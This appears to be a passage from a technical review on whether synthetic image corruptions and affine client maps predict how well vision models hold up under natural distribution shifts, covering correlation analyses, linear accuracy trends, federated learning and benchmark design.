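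The paper doesn't state how many models were compared, but it lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. The last column below gives a rough 95% interval, assuming 26 independent models.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
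| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true intervals are wider, because many of the models are closely related, such as six sizes of one architecture. The results for fog and brightness are compatible with no relation. The brightness corruption is also an odd match for night, since it makes pictures lighter. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's resemblance to a real condition is not a reliable guide to how well it predicts performance in that condition.

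The study uses raw scores and does not control for ordinary accuracy. This matters because *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, from the same group, finds that segmentation models with better scores on ordinary images also tend to do better on corrupted ones. A partial correlation shows how much could be left after a correction. If $r_{sn}$ is the correlation between synthetic and natural scores, and $r_{sa}$ and $r_{na}$ are their correlations with ordinary accuracy, then

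$$r_{sn\cdot a} = \frac{r_{sn} - r_{sa}\,r_{na}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{na}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{sn} = 0.759$, the partial correlation is 0.53 if both other correlations are 0.70, but only 0.13 if both are 0.85. The researchers have the scores needed to calculate the actual value, which would be more informative than any figure in the table.

The 0.24 of 2020 and the 0.76 of 2025 don't contradict each other. The 2025 figure shows that synthetic corruptions can help someone choose among existing segmentation models for use in bad weather, though ordinary accuracy might serve almost as well. The 2020 figure concerns what a model gains beyond its ordinary accuracy, which is what a paper proposing a robustness method has to show. The natural shifts also differ, since snow and fog degrade an image in ways the corruptions deliberately imitate, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to change nothing.

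### When accuracies before and after a shift lie on a line

Effective robustness depends on the baseline $\beta$, and a baseline exists only if ordinary models follow a common trend. Miller and colleagues looked for such trends in more than 3,000 models. They transformed accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which works much like log-odds. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on a newly collected version had an $R^2$ of 0.997. The $R^2$ was 0.990 for synthetic fog and 0.940 for synthetic brightness. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line.

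They explain the lines with a simple model of the data. There are two equally common classes, $y = \pm 1$, and an image is $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every one of $d$ directions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

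The shift changes the class mean to $a\mu + b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the noise by $g$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{b}{g\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $a/g$. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and a random direction, typically about $1/\sqrt d$. With probability at least $1-q$, the deviation from the line is at most $\frac{b}{g\sigma}\sqrt{2\log(2/q)/d}$. In one of the paper's simulations, $a = 0.7$ and $g = 1$, so a classifier with 90% accuracy should fall to about 81.5%, and one with 80% accuracy to about 72.2%, regardless of how either was trained.

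The argument holds only if the direction $\Delta$ is independent of the classifier. If an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models, the linear relationship can disappear. Reisizadeh and colleagues choose their worst-case affine maps this way, so there is no reason to expect ordinary accuracy to predict the maps' effect. The argument can also fail for pretrained models, because the extra data may contain information about the shift.

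The trend can also fail when the shift changes the shape of the noise and not just its size. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the linear fit was poor for noise that was independent at every pixel, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images.

### What the model implies for affine maps

Miller and colleagues don't discuss clients with affine maps, but their model is easy to extend. Let the noise have covariance $\Sigma$ and write $z = \theta^\top\mu/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$, so that ordinary accuracy is $\Phi(z)$. If a client applies $x \to \Lambda x$ and the classifier stays the same, $z$ becomes

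$$z' = \frac{\theta^\top\Lambda\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Lambda\Sigma\Lambda^\top\theta}}.$$

For a uniform gain, $\Lambda = cI$, $c$ cancels and every classifier of this type keeps its accuracy. A classifier with a nonzero threshold can lose accuracy. For other maps, the effect on accuracy depends on which features the classifier uses.

Farnia and colleagues multiplied every pixel value by an independent random gain between 0.5 and 1.5. This shift could affect two classifiers with 90% accuracy differently if one adds up sums of neighbouring pixels and the other adds up differences between them. If the noise in neighbouring pixels has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, most of it cancels in a difference, leaving a variance of 0.10. The random gains disrupt this cancellation and raise the variance to 0.27 on average, whereas the variance of a sum rises only from 3.90 to 4.07. With many pairs,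 the classifier that uses sums would keep about 90% accuracy and the other would fall to about 78%. Measured against a single baseline, the first would therefore appear more robust only because of its choice of features.

An offset $\delta$ moves both classes in the same direction, which helps one and harms the other:

$$\mathrm{acc}_2 = \tfrac12\big[\Phi(z+t) + \Phi(z-t)\big], \qquad t = \frac{\theta^\top\delta}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}.$$

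A uniform brightening has no effect on a classifier whose weights add up to zero, while a classifier with $t = 1$ drops from 90% accuracy to 80%. If the noise is the same in every direction, the standard deviation of $t$ under a random offset is the offset's standard deviation divided by that of the pixels. For CIFAR-10 this is about 0.02 in the recipe of Reisizadeh and colleagues, and about 4 in that of Farnia and colleagues if pixels run from 0 to 1. With the second recipe, a 90% classifier would fall below 54% accuracy on half of all new clients. Neither recipe gives a useful baseline for comparing models trained on unaltered images, because the first barely changes accuracy and the second brings most models close to guessing unless they can adapt.

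These predictions come from a linear classifier and artificial noise, so a real network may behave differently. They are still a reason to check the trend before calculating effective robustness on any affine shift.

Accuracy on the original data does not always predict accuracy under a natural colour shift. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread, though strong augmentation reduced it considerably. Schoenpflug and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's performance on the original slides was a poor predictor of how steady it would be when they altered the slides to match measured stains.

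*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with irrelevant or misleading features can make accuracy before a shift negatively correlated with accuracy after it. Colored MNIST has both label noise and a misleading feature, colour. Before the shift, a model that uses colour is 10 percentage points more accurate than one that uses shape, but after the shift it is 65 points less accurate.

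### Choosing better corruptions

If only some corruptions predict natural robustness, a benchmark could keep those and drop the rest. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, group corruptions by overlap. Two corruptions overlap if models that resist one tend to resist the other, as is likely for two kinds of pixel noise. They argue that a benchmark's ability to predict natural robustness depends on how many groups it covers, how evenly it represents them and how many corruptions it contains.

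The 2020 results illustrate why balance matters. The corruption average of Taori and colleagues includes four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), and for the saved files each has a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with robustness on ImageNetV2. Together they have four times the weight of brightness, which has a correlation of 0.56. But selecting corruptions because they correlate with one natural test set carries the same risk as any other tuning. Someone who kept brightness and dropped noise because of the ImageNetV2 results would have kept the worse predictor for the video test, where the correlation is 0.22 for brightness and 0.71 for Gaussian noise. The selection needs to be checked on natural shifts that weren't used to make it.

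The strength of the corruption matters as well as its type. In *CNS-Bench*, the ranking of classifiers changed with the level of contrast and with the strength of shifts made with an image generator, such as added snow or a cartoon style. A correlation measured at one severity, like the 0.759 for street scenes, may therefore not hold at another.

### Models trained on web images

Most of these correlations come from models trained only on ImageNet. Current models are often trained on billions of web images, so most common corruptions are no longer new to them. *LAION-C* reports that scores on the older robustness benchmarks are levelling off near their maximum. The models did much worse on its six new distortions, though the best models matched or beat the best human participants.

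The older tests of common corruptions have probably become too easy to reveal differences between the best models. Natural test sets have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a large network on a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram has plenty of drawings and toys, which ImageNet's annotators had been told to leave out. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet lowered its error by only 1.1 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks and the amounts of data differ, but prior exposure to such images probably explains much of the gap.

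The same reasoning applies to client maps. Many pictures on the web are too dark, too yellow or oversaturated, so a pretrained network's training data already includes most moderate gains, offsets and tints. It includes few photographs with red and blue exchanged and almost none with an independent gain at every pixel, mainly because no camera produces them. Making a shift strange enough to be new to a web-trained model will therefore usually make it less like a real one.

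### From corruptions to client maps

Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from centrally trained models tested on corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather. None of these studies gave each client its own affine map, trained a federated model and then measured robustness on photographs from real devices. Kim and colleagues came closest with HeteroSwitch. Its relative gain was 24.4% on random recolouring but 0.2% on users' own photographs, though this comparison covers only one method and the tasks differed.

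Some of the evidence carries over. A brightness or saturation corruption at a fixed severity resembles a single client, because it alters all test images in much the same way. The correlations of 0.34 to 0.56 for these operations are therefore the nearest available estimate for a shared model facing a mild pixel-value shift. Training on brightness changes did not improve robustness on ImageNetV2, which suggests that methods tailored to one map may not help with natural shifts. The need to control for ordinary accuracy applies to any shift. The results don't cover personalised methods such as FedOT, because the tested models received no data from the client and could not adapt to it.

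A researcher can apply the same analysis to client maps with modest effort:

1. Train 20 or more ordinary FedAvg models that differ in size, training time and amount of data.
2. Test each one on unaltered images, on the synthetic clients and on images from real devices with the same classes.
3. Plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for each shift. If the points don't follow a line, report the plot and don't calculate effective robustness.
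4. Otherwise, calculate the effective and relative robustness of each specialised method on both shifts, choosing all settings by the same rule, as DomainBed does.
5. Correlate effective robustness on the synthetic clients with effective robustness on the real devices.

Testing whether success on synthetic shifts predicts success on natural ones requires more methods than most papers compare. With five methods, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten the threshold is 0.63, and with 26 it is 0.39. If a paper tests five methods and the same one wins on both kinds of shift, that is encouraging evidence about the winning method, but it isn't enough to establish that the synthetic test predicts the natural one.
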